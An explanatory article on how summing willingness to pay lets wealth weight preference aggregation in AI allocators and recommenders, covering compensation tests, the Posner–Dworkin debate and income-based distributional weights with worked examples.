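# Wealth weighting when AI systems aggregate preferences through monetary measures

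## How willingness to pay brings wealth into a total

Wealth weighting is the extra influence that richer people get when someone adds up preferences in money. A transport agency adds up preferences this way when it compares two road schemes by what travellers would pay for each, and so does an online marketplace that gives a scarce slot to the highest bidder. What a person would pay depends on both how much they want the outcome and how much money they have, so the total mixes the two.

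This is an old problem in welfare economics, which judges outcomes by how well off people are under them. It now also arises in AI systems that choose for many people at once. These include recommenders, which choose or rank what people see; allocators, which decide who gets a scarce good, service or priority; software agents that bargain for their users; and value learners, which infer what people want from their choices or judgements and act on it. Hardly anyone disputes the short piece of arithmetic behind the problem, but economists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about what the designers of such systems should do. Some would count every dollar equally, and others would count a poor person's dollar for more. A third group would replace money with equal budgets or votes, and a fourth would keep certain choices away from money altogether.

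### Utility and its stand-in

Economists use "utility" in two senses. In the thin sense, it only ranks options. If Ann prefers tea to coffee, tea gets the higher number, but the size of the gap means nothing. In the richer sense, it measures how well off a person is, so a gain can be large or small. Nyborg points out in *Project Evaluation with Democratic Decision-Making* that adding up gains across people requires the richer sense. It also requires interpersonal comparisons, which are judgements that one person's gain in wellbeing is larger or smaller than another's.

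Nobody can observe utility directly, so analysts usually use money as a stand-in. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most money a person would give up to get an outcome. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least money a person would take to give up an outcome or an entitlement. Which one applies depends on who holds which entitlements at the start. For people living beside a polluted lake, the relevant figure is what they would pay to have it cleaned if they have no right to clean water, or what they would take to put up with the pollution if they do. *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?* (Fleurbaey and Hammitt, 2024) describes the standard method, in which an analyst compares the total WTP of the people who gain from a project with the total WTA of the people it harms.

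Willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept compensation are close when little is at stake, but they can be far apart when a lot is, because a person's wealth caps only what they can pay. A person can pay at most everything they have to avoid certain death, but there may be no sum that would persuade them to accept it.

The other factor is the marginal utility of money, how much one more dollar adds to a person's wellbeing. Economists usually assume that it falls as wealth rises. *Economics in Two Lessons* (2015) gives the example of an extra hundred dollars, which might mean that a very poor person can eat or that someone slightly better off can keep their home, but which a person making a million dollars a year would barely notice.

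The diminishing marginal utility of money is an assumption, though a very common one. Lawsky, in *On the Edge*, observes that tax scholars have relied on it for some sixty years while legal academics gave it little extended attention. Layard and colleagues (2008), whose results Nyborg reports, used happiness surveys from 50 countries and found that marginal utility drops by 1.26 percent when household income rises by 1 percent. Economists call that percentage the elasticity of marginal utility, ε. Oswald (2005), in *On the Common Claim that Happiness Equations Demonstrate Diminishing Marginal Utility*, objects that the curve in such data might come from the way people turn feelings into survey scores, and the feelings themselves might rise in a straight line. This is a good reason to distrust the exact figure but a weaker reason to doubt that marginal utility falls, since people who are short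 of money spend it on food and rent first.

### The weight inside the sum

Write w for a person's wealth, v(w) for the utility they get from having it to spend, Δu for the utility they would gain from some outcome, and m for their WTP. They will pay up to the point where the loss from being m dollars poorer cancels the gain:

v(w) − v(w − m) = Δu

Bar-Gill, in *Willingness to Pay*, builds a whole analysis of government policymaking on this equation. When m is small compared with w, the left-hand side is roughly m times v′(w), where v′(w) is the marginal utility of money at wealth w. Dividing through gives

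m ≈ Δu / v′(w)

and adding over everyone affected gives

total WTP ≈ Σ Δuᵢ / v′(wᵢ).

So an unweighted sum of WTP is a weighted sum of utility gains. Each person's gain is multiplied by 1/v′(w), which rises with wealth because v′(w) falls. A common choice for v is the natural logarithm, v(w) = ln w. Then v′(w) is 1/w and the multiplier is w, so a person with five times the wealth counts five times as much per unit of wellbeing. The logarithm corresponds to an ε of 1. If the survey figure of 1.26 held for wealth as well as income, the same person would count about 7.6 times as much.

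Nyborg compares the marginal utility of money to an exchange rate. A shopper can compare two computers priced in Norwegian kroner without knowing the exchange rate, and willingness to pay likewise ranks the options correctly for any single person. But comparing a price in kroner with one in dollars requires the rate. Adding up different people's raw willingness to pay is like adding kroner to dollars without converting them.

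Fleurbaey and Hammitt show that any unit of account, not just money, favours people who have a lot of it, as long as people give it up more readily the more they have. If an analyst measured benefits in the years of life people would give up for them, the total would tend to favour people who expect to live long.

### One appointment, two users

Suppose an AI assistant has one priority appointment to give and ranks users by willingness to pay (WTP). User A has $100,000 and would gain 0.01 units of utility from the appointment. User B has $20,000 and would gain 0.03. Both get utility ln w from wealth w, so each user's WTP is m = w(1 − e^(−Δu)), where Δu is the utility gained from the appointment.

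| | Wealth | Gain in utility | Multiplier 1/v′(w) | Approximate WTP | Exact WTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | $100,000 | 0.01 | 100,000 | $1,000 | $995 |
| User B | $20,000 | 0.03 | 20,000 | $600 | $591 |

The assistant gives the appointment to A, although B would gain three times as much. B would have to gain about 0.051, slightly more than five times A's gain, to tie with A.

The "slightly more" is there because each dollar B gives up makes the next one harder to part with. This effect hardly matters when the stakes are small, but it dominates when they are large. Once A's gain passes about 0.22, A would pay more than $20,000, which is everything B has, so no gain to B, however large, could win the appointment.

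Bar-Gill applied a similar calculation to American wealth figures, first comparing a person at the 60th percentile, with about $170,000, to one at the 40th, with about $50,000. For minor policies, a comparison of WTP could favour the richer person's policy even when the poorer person's would produce about 3.4 times as much utility, which is the ratio of their wealth. For the most far-reaching policies, the factor reached almost 17. Between the 70th and 30th percentiles, it ranged from about 14 to 200. These numbers depend on the logarithm and on treating v as the same function for everyone. Bar-Gill offers them to demonstrate the method, but the pattern is still useful, since the distortion is greatest where the stakes for the individual are highest.

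Wealth affected the total in the example even though the assistant never looked at anyone's bank balance. Nyborg describes a government that must run a power line through one of two recreation areas. The areas are alike in cost, environmental damage, number of visitors and how much the visitors care. Visitors to the first area have higher incomes, but the government does not know this. A correctly conducted study finds a higher total WTP for protecting the first area, so the government runs the line through the second. If it must then choose between the same areas for a hazardous waste dump, the second area loses again. This bias favors the higher-income group each time, so it does not tend to average out over many decisions as ordinary measurement error would.

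One could defend the unweighted total as a value judgement, and Nyborg works out what that judgement would have to be. A social welfare function ranks outcomes by the wellbeing of everyone affected. For the unweighted total to match such a function, the function must weight each person's wellbeing in inverse proportion to how much an extra dollar adds to it. Utilitarians, who count equal gains in wellbeing equally, cannot accept that unless an extra dollar adds the same amount to everyone's wellbeing, and egalitarians have even less reason to accept it.

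### When a low figure is the right answer

WTP is still a good measure for some decisions. Bar-Gill separates policies that the people affected pay for themselves from policies that someone else pays for. Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to spend $800 of each user's own money on a service that would bring that user the same gains as the appointment. User A would come out slightly ahead. User B would lose about 0.041 units of utility by paying and gain only 0.03, so buying it for B would be a mistake. B's lower WTP is the right guide here because it reflects B's better uses for the $800. WTP becomes misleading when the benefit is free to whoever gets it, or when one person's gain is another's loss. B's other uses for the money are then irrelevant to the decision, but they still lower B's WTP.

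Government practice is mixed. The US Department of Transportation values an hour saved by air and high-speed rail passengers more highly than an hour saved by bus passengers, explicitly because air and rail passengers are richer and would pay more. But Bar-Gill notes that agencies generally use one average figure for the whole population when they value the risk of death.

The best-known rule for adding up gains and losses is the Kaldor-Hicks test. A change passes if the gainers could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay the compensation.

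Suppose B already holds the appointment and the assistant is considering moving it to A. B's WTA is about $609 and A's WTP is $995, so the move passes. If A handed B $800, both would be better off: the money would raise B's utility by 0.039, more than the appointment was worth, and A would keep a gain of 0.002. If the assistant makes the move and no money changes hands, B is down 0.03 and A is up 0.01. B loses the slot because B would have been cheap to compensate, and then gets no compensation. (Whether a payment that never happens can justify anything is a long-running dispute.)

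### The assumption that removes the problem

Much of the theory behind automated markets rules out this difficulty by assumption. Auction theorists usually assume quasi-linear utility, under which a person's utility is the value of what they get minus what they pay. Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, write it as u(z) = v − z, where v is now the value of the chosen option and z is the payment. Paying a dollar lowers everyone's utility by exactly one unit. The marginal utility of money is therefore 1 for everyone, every multiplier 1/v′(w) is 1, and total WTP equals total utility.

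In the appointment example, an auction theorist would record A's value as $995 and B's as $591, and conclude that A should have the appointment. The model omits the fact that B would gain three times as much from it as A, because "value" in the model means value in dollars.

Wealth enters the total again if each person's utility is v − αz, where v is the good's value to them, z is what they pay, and α is how much a dollar matters to them. Their willingness to pay (WTP) is then v/α. In an auction that rewards honest bidding, each person's best bid is still their true WTP, but the good goes to the person with the highest v/α, who may not have the highest v.

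Theorists have a respectable reason for assuming quasi-linearity. Ma and colleagues list familiar cases where the assumption fails, such as limited budgets and wealth effects. But they also show that the good behaviour of standard mechanisms depends on the extra amount a person would pay for one option over another not changing with how much they are already paying. They prove that adding even one type of person who violates this condition to the quasi-linear types has a severe consequence when there are three or more options: any mechanism with the usual desirable properties must let a single participant dictate the outcome.

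That result describes each person's own trade-offs and gives no reason to suppose that a dollar matters equally to different people. *Redistribution through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2018) assumes a constant trade-off between the good and money for each participant, which keeps the mathematics manageable, but lets money be worth more to some participants than to others. In this model, the standard approach gives everyone's dollar the same weight and so commits the designer to the Kaldor-Hicks outcome, one of many that a designer might prefer. In the version published in *Econometrica*, Dworczak and colleagues (2021) study a planner who trades efficiency against redistribution. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a review of the field, dates the arrival of distributional goals to 2021, though the idea is older. Martin Weitzman argued in 1977 that rationing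 can beat prices when willingness to pay is a poor guide to need.

Fleurbaey and Hammitt ask when the unweighted total would agree with a broad family of social welfare functions, whatever the distribution of money. They find that this happens essentially only in the quasi-linear case, where every distribution of the same total is equally good. A designer who adopts quasi-linearity as a description of wellbeing therefore accepts, perhaps without noticing, that it makes no difference who has the money.

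How far the total goes wrong in a market depends on why WTP varies there. Dworczak, in *Inequality and Market Design*, describes WTP as a mixture of taste for the good and the opportunity cost of money, or what else the person could do with it. If people differ mainly in taste, as they might over concert recordings, a high bid is decent evidence of a large gain. Dworczak expects the link between low WTP and hardship to be strongest for expensive necessities such as health care and housing.

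Purchases alone do not show which kind of market a designer is in, because a low v/α might mean a small v or a large α. Allen and Rehbeck (2021), in *Obstacles to Redistribution Through Markets and One Solution*, prove that demand data cannot identify the features of the mixture that a redistributive planner needs. They find a solution when the quality of the good is observable and varies for reasons unrelated to the buyers. Without something like this variation, more purchase data improves a system's estimate of WTP but not its estimate of the gain in wellbeing.

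### Where money gets in

Money can influence an AI system in several ways, not all of which look like a price. The most obvious is a bid, where users or advertisers offer a sum and the system favours the highest. A revenue target has a similar effect without any bidding, because a system that learns to maximise income learns to favour the people who spend most. A system can also estimate willingness to pay from behaviour, as online platforms do when they use consumer data to personalise prices. *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (Augias, Ghersengorin and Barreto, 2024) shows that dividing customers into groups to maximise their total surplus can favour the wealthier ones. Finally, a designer may use past spending as a proxy for need, and the system then treats people who went without because they could not pay as if they had needed less.

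## The case for counting every dollar equally

A designer might still leave the total unweighted. The economists and lawyers who defend that choice argue that adding up dollars is a good way to find changes worth making, even though it does not add up wellbeing. They have generally not believed that a dollar matters as much to a rich person as to a poor one. Their reasons are that the method needs no comparisons of wellbeing between people, that prices hold information no planner could collect, that people can share a larger total afterwards, and that most people will gain over many decisions.

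### Compensation in place of comparison

The compensation test came out of a dispute about the Corn Laws, the British duties on imported grain that Parliament repealed in 1846. Repeal lowered the price of grain and the incomes of landlords. In 1938 the economist Roy Harrod wrote that calling this a gain for the community required treating the people affected as equal in some sense. Lionel Robbins, who denied that science could compare one person's satisfaction with another's, agreed that the free traders had relied on an arbitrary assumption. If that was right, economists could recommend very little, since nearly every policy hurts someone.

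Nicholas Kaldor answered in a 1939 note, which Hausman (2007) reprints in *The Philosophy of Economics*. Kaldor accepted Robbins's view of comparisons but denied that it mattered here. He assumed that total money income stays the same, so whatever income the landlords lose, other people gain. The government can tax those gains and give the money to the landlords. Everyone then has the same income as before and pays less for grain. Nobody has to decide whether a landlord's loss is bigger than a labourer's gain, because after compensation there is no loss. Kaldor thought that whether the government should actually pay the landlords was a political question on which economists had no special authority.

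In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) compared aggregating people's preferences to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. Investigators could use a thermometer of their own, but Hicks thought that method was for prophets and reformers. Combining the readings requires weights, and he saw no reason to prefer one set to another, equal weights included. He also faulted Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou, the leading welfare economists of the previous generations, for ignoring differences in the marginal utility of money between rich and poor. To avoid choosing weights, he proposed looking for reorganisations that would still show a net advantage after the gainers had compensated the losers.

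So the founders of the test treated a dollar as a means of payment rather than an equal unit of wellbeing. A payment can make a deal possible however much each side values a dollar.

Both men added caveats. Kaldor warned that a rise in national income is not always enough, because workers who have to leave jobs they enjoy need more than their old income to be as well off as before. Hicks observed that reforms had usually gone through without compensation, so that progress had "accumulated a roll of victims". He did not think that losers always deserve compensation, since some took a risk they should have foreseen. But he wanted economists to pair each reform with some measure to compensate the losers, and to approve it only if the whole package was good after counting any harm the compensation did to production. This rule is stricter than the one now named after him, and he expected it to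 exclude many reforms that offered only a small gain.

### What a price can tell a planner

By 1971 the American economist Arnold Harberger thought his profession needed an agreed convention. Jenkins, Kuo and Harberger (2011), in *Principles Underlying the Economic Analysis of Projects*, restate the three postulates he proposed. The first is that the competitive demand price of one more unit measures its value to the buyer, the second is that the competitive supply price measures what it costs to provide, and the third is that analysts should add up costs and benefits regardless of who gets them. Part of the appeal is practical, because two teams assessing the same dam by the same rules can check each other's sums.

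Jenkins and colleagues use a new cement plant to explain the first two postulates. Suppose the plant sells 100 tonnes a day, and the extra supply pushes the price down from $100 a tonne to $90. Customers buy 60 more tonnes a day, and older plants make 40 fewer. The extra cement goes to uses that customers value at between $90 and $100 a tonne, and the older plants free up labour and fuel worth about as much per tonne. At an average of $95 a tonne, the benefit is $9,500 a day, which the analyst compares with the new plant's costs. The plant's revenue is $9,000. The analyst can calculate the benefit without knowing what anyone builds with the cement or where the released workers go.

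Friedrich Hayek made the general argument for relying on prices in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). If a source of tin dries up, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users everywhere use less of it, without needing to know which of the two happened. No planner could gather everything those users know about their own needs and substitutes. Prices also discourage exaggeration. If an AI assistant asks users how urgent their cases are, they all have a reason to say "very" unless they have to pay for priority.

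This is a strong argument for Harberger's first two postulates, but the third does not follow from them, because prices do not show how much a dollar matters to each buyer. Jenkins and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They say that "a dollar is valued at a dollar" when the aim is to measure efficiency, but they also break the total down by who gains and who loses, and they are willing to add value for projects that help meet the basic needs of the poor.

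### A larger total, many times over

The cement plant may also pollute a neighbourhood. Jenkins and colleagues would still build it if the gains outweighed the losses, because the gainers could compensate the losers. A defender can add that nobody needs to arrange a payment for every project, since a society that always takes the larger total has more to share and can share it through general taxation.

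Hicks offered a further reason in *The Rehabilitation of Consumers' Surplus* (1941). He argued that if a community made every improvement of this kind it could find, and made no other changes to production, there was a strong probability that almost everyone would be better off after enough time. The idea is that someone who loses from one project, such as a new road, may gain from a later one, such as a bridge.

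Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, brought this way of thinking into law. Glick and Lozada (2021), in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, explain why lawyers needed the compensation test. A lawsuit always has a loser, so judges can't use a standard that forbids any change with losers. Posner proposed that judges should maximise wealth, meaning the value of everything in society, measured by what people would pay for things they don't own and accept for things they do. In *The Economics of Justice and the Criterion of Wealth Maximization*, a review of Posner's 1981 book, Hammond reports that Posner considered this a better basis for ethics than utilitarianism. If a thief would enjoy a necklace more than its owner does, utilitarianism counts that in the thief's favour, whereas wealth maximisation requires the thief to be able to pay, and people mostly get money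 by providing things that others want.

Posner acknowledged this implication in his textbook *Economic Analysis of Law*, using the example of a scarce hormone extract. A poor family needs it to save their child from dwarfism but cannot afford it. A rich family wants it to make a child of normal height a few inches taller. In Posner's sense of the word, the extract is more valuable to the rich family, though he agreed that it would bring more happiness to the poor one.

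Posner accepted such results because he thought people had, in a sense, consented to them. People who buy lottery tickets and lose have agreed to the risk of losing, and *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm* (Posner, 1980) applies the same reasoning to legal rules. Suppose one rule makes drivers pay for every accident they cause, while a second, which is cheaper to run, makes them pay only when they were careless. Before anyone knows who will be hurt, every driver would choose the second rule because it lowers everyone's insurance costs. A driver who is later injured and gets nothing has already been compensated through lower premiums.

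### When a change and its undoing both pass

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found that Kaldor's test can approve a change and also approve reversing it, because the size of a total can depend on who is rich.

Suppose Ann and Ben eat only apples and pears. Ann values an apple as much as two pears, and Ben values a pear as much as two apples. Ann gets 2 points for each apple and 1 for each pear, and Ben gets the reverse. The argument uses these points only to rank each person's own baskets, not to compare Ann with Ben. Plan 1 yields 20 apples and 10 pears, while plan 2 yields 10 apples and 20 pears.

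| | Ann has | Ann's points | Ben has | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 5 apples | 10 | 15 apples, 10 pears | 35 |
| Plan 2 | 10 apples, 15 pears | 35 | 5 pears | 10 |
| Plan 2, if Ann gave Ben 14 pears | 10 apples, 1 pear | 21 | 19 pears | 38 |
| Plan 1, if Ben gave Ann 14 apples | 19 apples | 38 | 1 apple, 10 pears | 21 |

Under plan 1, a switch to plan 2 passes, because Ann could then give Ben 14 pears and both would be better off than before. But Ann doesn't have to give him the pears. If she keeps them and Ben proposes switching back, that passes too, because Ben could then give Ann 14 apples and both would be better off than under plan 2. An allocator that made every change that passed would alternate between the plans forever.

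Under plan 1, Ben owns most of the fruit, so his tastes set the rate of exchange and a pear trades for two apples. At that rate, the first harvest is worth 40 apples and the second 50. Under plan 2, Ann owns most of the fruit, an apple trades for two pears, and the first harvest is worth 50 pears and the second 40. Each harvest is worth less than the other at its own prices. This is awkward for Kaldor, who wanted to settle questions about production first and leave distribution to politics.

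Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and reversing it fails. This stops the alternation but leaves the two plans unranked. The stricter test can also rank option A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

Sometimes a transfer fails the test in both directions. Suppose the priority appointment from the earlier example is worth 0.1 units of utility to user A, who has $100,000, and 0.4 to user B, who has $20,000. If B holds it, A would pay at most $9,516 and B would want at least $9,836. If A holds it, B would pay at most $6,594 and A would want at least $10,517. Whoever has the appointment keeps it, so the test cannot help a designer decide who should get it initially. Glick and Lozada object more generally that measures of efficiency depend on who owned what at the start. They also call law and economics, in practice, an "apologist's tool" for the powerful,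 but the arithmetic here does not depend on the motives of the test's defenders.

### When the sum misleads

Analysts usually judge whether gainers could compensate losers by adding up compensating variations, rather than by looking for an actual redistribution of goods. A person's compensating variation is the amount of money that could be taken from them after a change to leave them as well off as they were before it. For a gainer, it is their willingness to pay (WTP) for the change. For a loser, it is negative, and its size is their willingness to accept (WTA). Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that a positive total does not guarantee that the gainers could compensate the losers.

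Suppose Ann and Ben share a fixed harvest of 10 apples and 10 pears. At first Ann has 5 apples and Ben has the rest. The fruit is then redivided so that Ann has 10 apples and 5 pears and Ben has 5 pears. No division of this harvest would make one of them better off than at first without making the other worse off, so Ann could not give Ben enough fruit to make up for his loss and still be better off than she was at first.

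Prices now reflect Ann's tastes, with apples at $2 and pears at $1. Ann has $25 worth of fruit and would need $10 worth to get the original 10 points, so Ann's compensating variation is +$15. Ben has $5 worth and would need $12.50 worth to get the original 25 points, so Ben's is −$7.50. The total is +$7.50, even though there is no gain to share.

Ben's figure is mistaken because with $12.50 he would buy twelve and a half pears, and there are only ten. If Ann tried to compensate Ben, the price of pears would rise and the apparent surplus would disappear. Undoing the reshuffle also gives a total of +$7.50, by the same calculation with the names swapped, so a system could pass the same fruit back and forth and record a gain every time.

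Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson found in 1990 that, where prices can change, the sum of compensating variations ranks outcomes consistently only if, essentially, everyone, rich or poor, spends an extra dollar in the same way. Moving money between people then doesn't change what they buy in total, so prices don't change either. Real households don't meet this condition, since poorer ones spend more of an extra dollar on food.

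*Social Consensus and the Value of Efficiency* argues that systematically pursuing wealth maximisation can make everybody worse off. This could happen in the fruit example if each reshuffle bruised an apple or two. The sum would still be positive for a while, but Ann and Ben would both end up with less.

Boadway's paradox arises only when a change is big enough to move prices, and Scitovsky's only when it shifts wealth enough to change what people would pay. Allocating one clinic appointment does neither, so the sum is a fair guide to whether the gainers could compensate the losers. The paradoxes are a greater concern for a system that allocates housing across a whole city or sets prices for a large part of a market.

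### Dworkin's book and Posner's retreat

Even a perfect measure of wealth would not show whether a society has any reason to want more of it. Dworkin (1980), in *Is Wealth a Value?*, argues that wealth in Posner's sense is not worth having for its own sake. In his example, Derek would sell a book he owns for $2, and Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book and gives it to Amartya without compensating Derek. Social wealth rises by $1. Dworkin then adds that Derek is poor and ill, that the book is one of his few comforts, and that he would sell it only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and will probably never read it.

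Dworkin, a philosopher of law, argues that the transfer does no good at all, rather than some good that its unfairness outweighs. If wealth were even one value among several, we would feel some regret at leaving the book with Derek, and he thinks we have nothing to regret.

A defender can fall back on the view that wealth is valuable as a means. Dworkin accepts that aiming at a stand-in can sometimes work better than aiming at the goal itself. But the defender then has to say what wealth is a means to, and show that maximising it achieves that goal more reliably than the alternatives. Pointing out that prosperous countries are pleasant to live in is not enough.

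In *The Value of Wealth*, Posner (1980) mostly defended wealth maximisation in this instrumental way, by pointing to the happiness, rights and sharing he expected to come with it. His theory also answers the example more directly. It holds that people should trade where bargaining is easy, so Derek and Amartya do not need a tyrant. This is a fair point about books, but it helps less with courts and allocators, which often have to decide because the people affected cannot bargain.

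On consent, Dworkin objected in *Why Efficiency?* (1980) that a rule being in someone's interest does not show that they agreed to it. The insurance example also favors the argument, because everyone in it is a driver facing similar risks. A pedestrian who never drives bears the same risk of injury but saves nothing on premiums.

Posner later made a weaker, mainly pragmatic argument in *The Problems of Jurisprudence* (1990), that people in societies with fairly free markets tend to be richer, freer and more content than people elsewhere. He still recommended wealth maximisation to judges in fields such as contracts and accidents, where they have little power to redistribute anything. This position is much easier to defend than wealth maximisation as a foundation for ethics. But the success of market societies is only weak evidence about any single allocation rule, because those societies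 also have taxes, public schools and many goods that they do not sell to the highest bidder.

### Who loses over the long run

The long-run argument can be checked with a small model. Suppose users A and B, with $100,000 and $20,000 as before, compete for a long series of minor appointments. For each appointment, each user's possible gain in wellbeing is a random number between zero and the same small maximum, so neither user tends to need the appointments more. The table gives average gains per appointment, as a share of that maximum.

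| Rule | Appointments going to A | A's average gain | B's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest WTP | 90% | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Largest gain in wellbeing | 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If A and B were equally rich, ranking by WTP would produce the bottom row, and both would do better than with a coin toss. This is the long-run result Hicks hoped for. If A is five times as rich as B, B does about a quarter as well as with a coin toss. More rounds do not help B, because repetition evens out luck but not the difference in wealth. If the appointments also help people earn money, as training or credit might, A's advantage will grow over time.

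A notorious World Bank memo shows the same pattern on a larger scale. In December 1991 Lawrence Summers, then the Bank's chief economist, suggested to colleagues that it should encourage dirty industries to move to poor countries, partly because illness and death cost the least in lost earnings where wages are lowest. Hausman and McPherson, who analyse the memo in the same anthology, say Summers was not seriously proposing this. They point out that moving pollution to poor countries without compensation would harm those countries, yet economists would still record a net benefit. Because the same reasoning applies to one pollutant after another, the country with the lowest wages loses repeatedly.

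In Kaldor's example the losers were landlords, so an analyst who gave extra weight to the poor would probably have favoured repeal too. In later arguments for free trade, the losers have been less wealthy. Glick and Lozada (2025) argue that trade has often done significant and lasting harm to workers, that the standard case for it depends on compensation that is only hypothetical, and that Hicks and Paul Samuelson both later retracted parts of the theory. This doesn't prove that workers would have done better under protection, but it is a reason not to assume that the losers from one change will be among the winners from the next.

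### What is left of the case

The argument from prices is the strongest. Even a designer who plans to weight dollars unequally needs to know what things cost and what each person would give up for them, and competitive prices are a very good source for both. But this argument only supports collecting the dollar figures, not any particular way of adding them.

Kaldor and Hicks were right that a change needs no interpersonal comparison if the gainers actually compensate the losers, as A would by giving B $800 for the appointment. For small changes, the unweighted sum is a reasonable test of whether such a deal is possible. But if the system moves the appointment and B gets nothing, whoever approves the move has to judge that B's loss is acceptable. Kaldor would have left that judgement to politicians. With an automated allocator, the designer has usually made that judgement in advance.

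People can share a larger total only if someone is able to redistribute it. Kaldor could assume a government with the power to tax. A booking system can redistribute money only if its designers build in a payment from A to B or its owner spends the proceeds on the users who lost out. Following Hicks, they should also subtract the cost of running these payments from the total.

The long-run argument has the narrowest scope. It works when later gains can make up for any single loss and the people affected either have similar wealth or have a willingness to pay that depends mainly on taste. A firm allocating computing time among departments with similar budgets might meet those conditions, but a system allocating medical care across a whole population would not, because wealth gaps are large and some losses are permanent.

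## The case for weighting dollars by income

A designer who doubts that the losers will ever receive compensation can correct the sum itself. The usual method is to multiply each person's monetary gain or loss by a distributional weight, which is higher for poorer people, and then add the results.

### The size of the distortion

Bar-Gill's widest comparison is between a person with about $280,000 and one with about $19,000, a 14.7-fold gap. With that gap, a government that chooses by willingness to pay (WTP) could pick one policy over another with 14.29 to 200 times the benefit.

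The 14.29 is the wealth ratio again, apart from rounding. The 200 arises because the poorer person runs out of money to offer. Bar-Gill assumes that nobody will offer so much that their wealth falls below subsistence, which he sets at about 13.5 percent of median wealth, or $13,500. So the poorer person can offer at most about $5,500, however much is at stake. The richer person would pay that much for a gain about 200 times smaller than the poorer person's gain from the largest policy.

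These results depend on how fast the marginal utility of money falls. Bar-Gill also works through a version with square-root instead of logarithmic utility, which lowers the elasticity of marginal utility, ε, from 1 to 0.5. Small bids then rise with the square root of wealth, so the same 14.7-fold gap distorts small decisions by a factor of about 3.8 instead of 14.7. That is still a large error for a measure that is supposed to find the bigger benefit.

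The error can also compound. If a government keeps choosing policies by willingness to pay (WTP), and those policies make rich people richer, WTP becomes a worse guide to the next decision. Bar-Gill points out that this could make the method self-defeating, because welfare economists use WTP mainly for the information it holds about what people want.

### Who pays, and whose figure counts

An agency can also correct for differences in wealth by applying one average WTP to everyone instead of using weights. Whether that helps depends on who pays for the policy, and Bar-Gill sets out the four combinations.

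| | Each person's own WTP | One average WTP for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone else pays** | Poor guide, biased towards the rich | Better guide, if rich and poor gain about equally from the benefit |
| **The people affected pay** | Good guide, though it can widen gaps in wealth | Poor guide, which can harm both rich and poor |

Suppose one policy would save 1,000 lives among the rich, another would save 2,000 among the poor, and general taxes would pay for either. Valuing each life by what that person would pay to reduce their risk of death might favour the first policy, while using the average across everyone favours the second. Averaging works here because nearly everyone wants to stay alive, but it would work less well for a benefit that only some people care about.

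The advice reverses in the bottom row because the people who benefit also pay. In the appointment example, user A has $100,000 and user B has $20,000. If a safety feature would bring either of them 0.03 units of utility, A would pay up to $2,955 for it and B up to $591, an average of $1,773. A regulator who relied on that average would require a $1,500 feature in a product that B buys, and B would pay about two and a half times what the feature was worth to B. The same regulator would reject a $2,500 feature in a product that A buys, although A would willingly pay for it.

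Distributional weights avoid this mistake if the analyst applies them to costs as well as benefits. Doubling both B's $591 benefit and B's $1,500 cost still leaves the feature costing more than it is worth. This is an advantage over averaging because in many policies the people affected pay part of the cost and taxpayers pay the rest.

### From a social welfare function to a weight

Scholars have written about distributional weights since the 1950s. Adler (2016), in *Benefit–Cost Analysis and Distributional Weights*, treats them as a practical way to apply a social welfare function. Such a function requires a measure of wellbeing that is comparable between people and a way to rank the resulting lists of wellbeing numbers.

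In Adler's example, Jim, Sue and Laura have wellbeing of 10, 30 and 40 under one outcome and 11, 25 and 40 under another. A utilitarian adds the numbers and prefers the first, by 80 to 76. Someone who gives priority to the worse off might prefer the second, because it is better for Jim, who has the least in both. The priority would have to be quite strong, for example if each doubling of a person's wellbeing cut the weight of an extra unit to a quarter.

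The standard weight comes from the utilitarian version. Write yᵢ for person i's income and u(yᵢ) for the wellbeing it brings, and assume that u is the same for everyone. Total wellbeing is

W = Σ u(yᵢ).

If a policy is worth a small amount of money, mᵢ, to person i, it raises that person's wellbeing by about mᵢ times the marginal utility of money, u′(yᵢ). So

ΔW ≈ Σ u′(yᵢ) mᵢ.

If ε is the same at every income, then u′(y) is proportional to y^(−ε). Dividing everything by the marginal utility of a person on the median income changes the units without changing which policy comes out ahead:

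ΔW / u′(y_median) ≈ Σ (yᵢ / y_median)^(−ε) mᵢ.

The number multiplying each person's money is the distributional weight, here written w:

w = (y / y_median)^(−ε).

A person with the median income has a weight of 1, so the total is in dollars as a median person would value them. The weight cancels the multiplier that gives richer people extra influence in the unweighted sum.

The derivation assumes that utilities can be compared between people, which sceptics reject, and that the changes being valued are small. Someone who wants to give priority to people with low wellbeing, as well as to people for whom a dollar does more good, can use the same formula with a higher ε. The value of ε can therefore reflect a finding about wellbeing, a view about inequality, or both, and analysts do not always say which.

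### The appointment again

Suppose the median is $40,000 and wealth can stand in for income. The table shows how the two bids for the priority appointment change with ε, given that user A would gain 0.01 units of utility from it and user B 0.03. The last column gives the gain A would need to win the appointment.

| ε | Weight on A | Weight on B | A's weighted bid | B's weighted bid | Gain A would need |
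|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | 1.00 | 1.00 | $995 | $591 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.41 | $629 | $836 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 2.00 | $398 | $1,182 | 0.030 |
| 1.4 | 0.28 | 2.64 | $276 | $1,560 | 0.058 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 4.00 | $159 | $2,364 | 0.160 |

The users in this example have logarithmic utility, so the correct ε is 1. In that row, A has to gain as much as B to win, which is what a utilitarian wants. The weighted bids of $398 and $1,182 are exactly what A and B would pay if each had $40,000.

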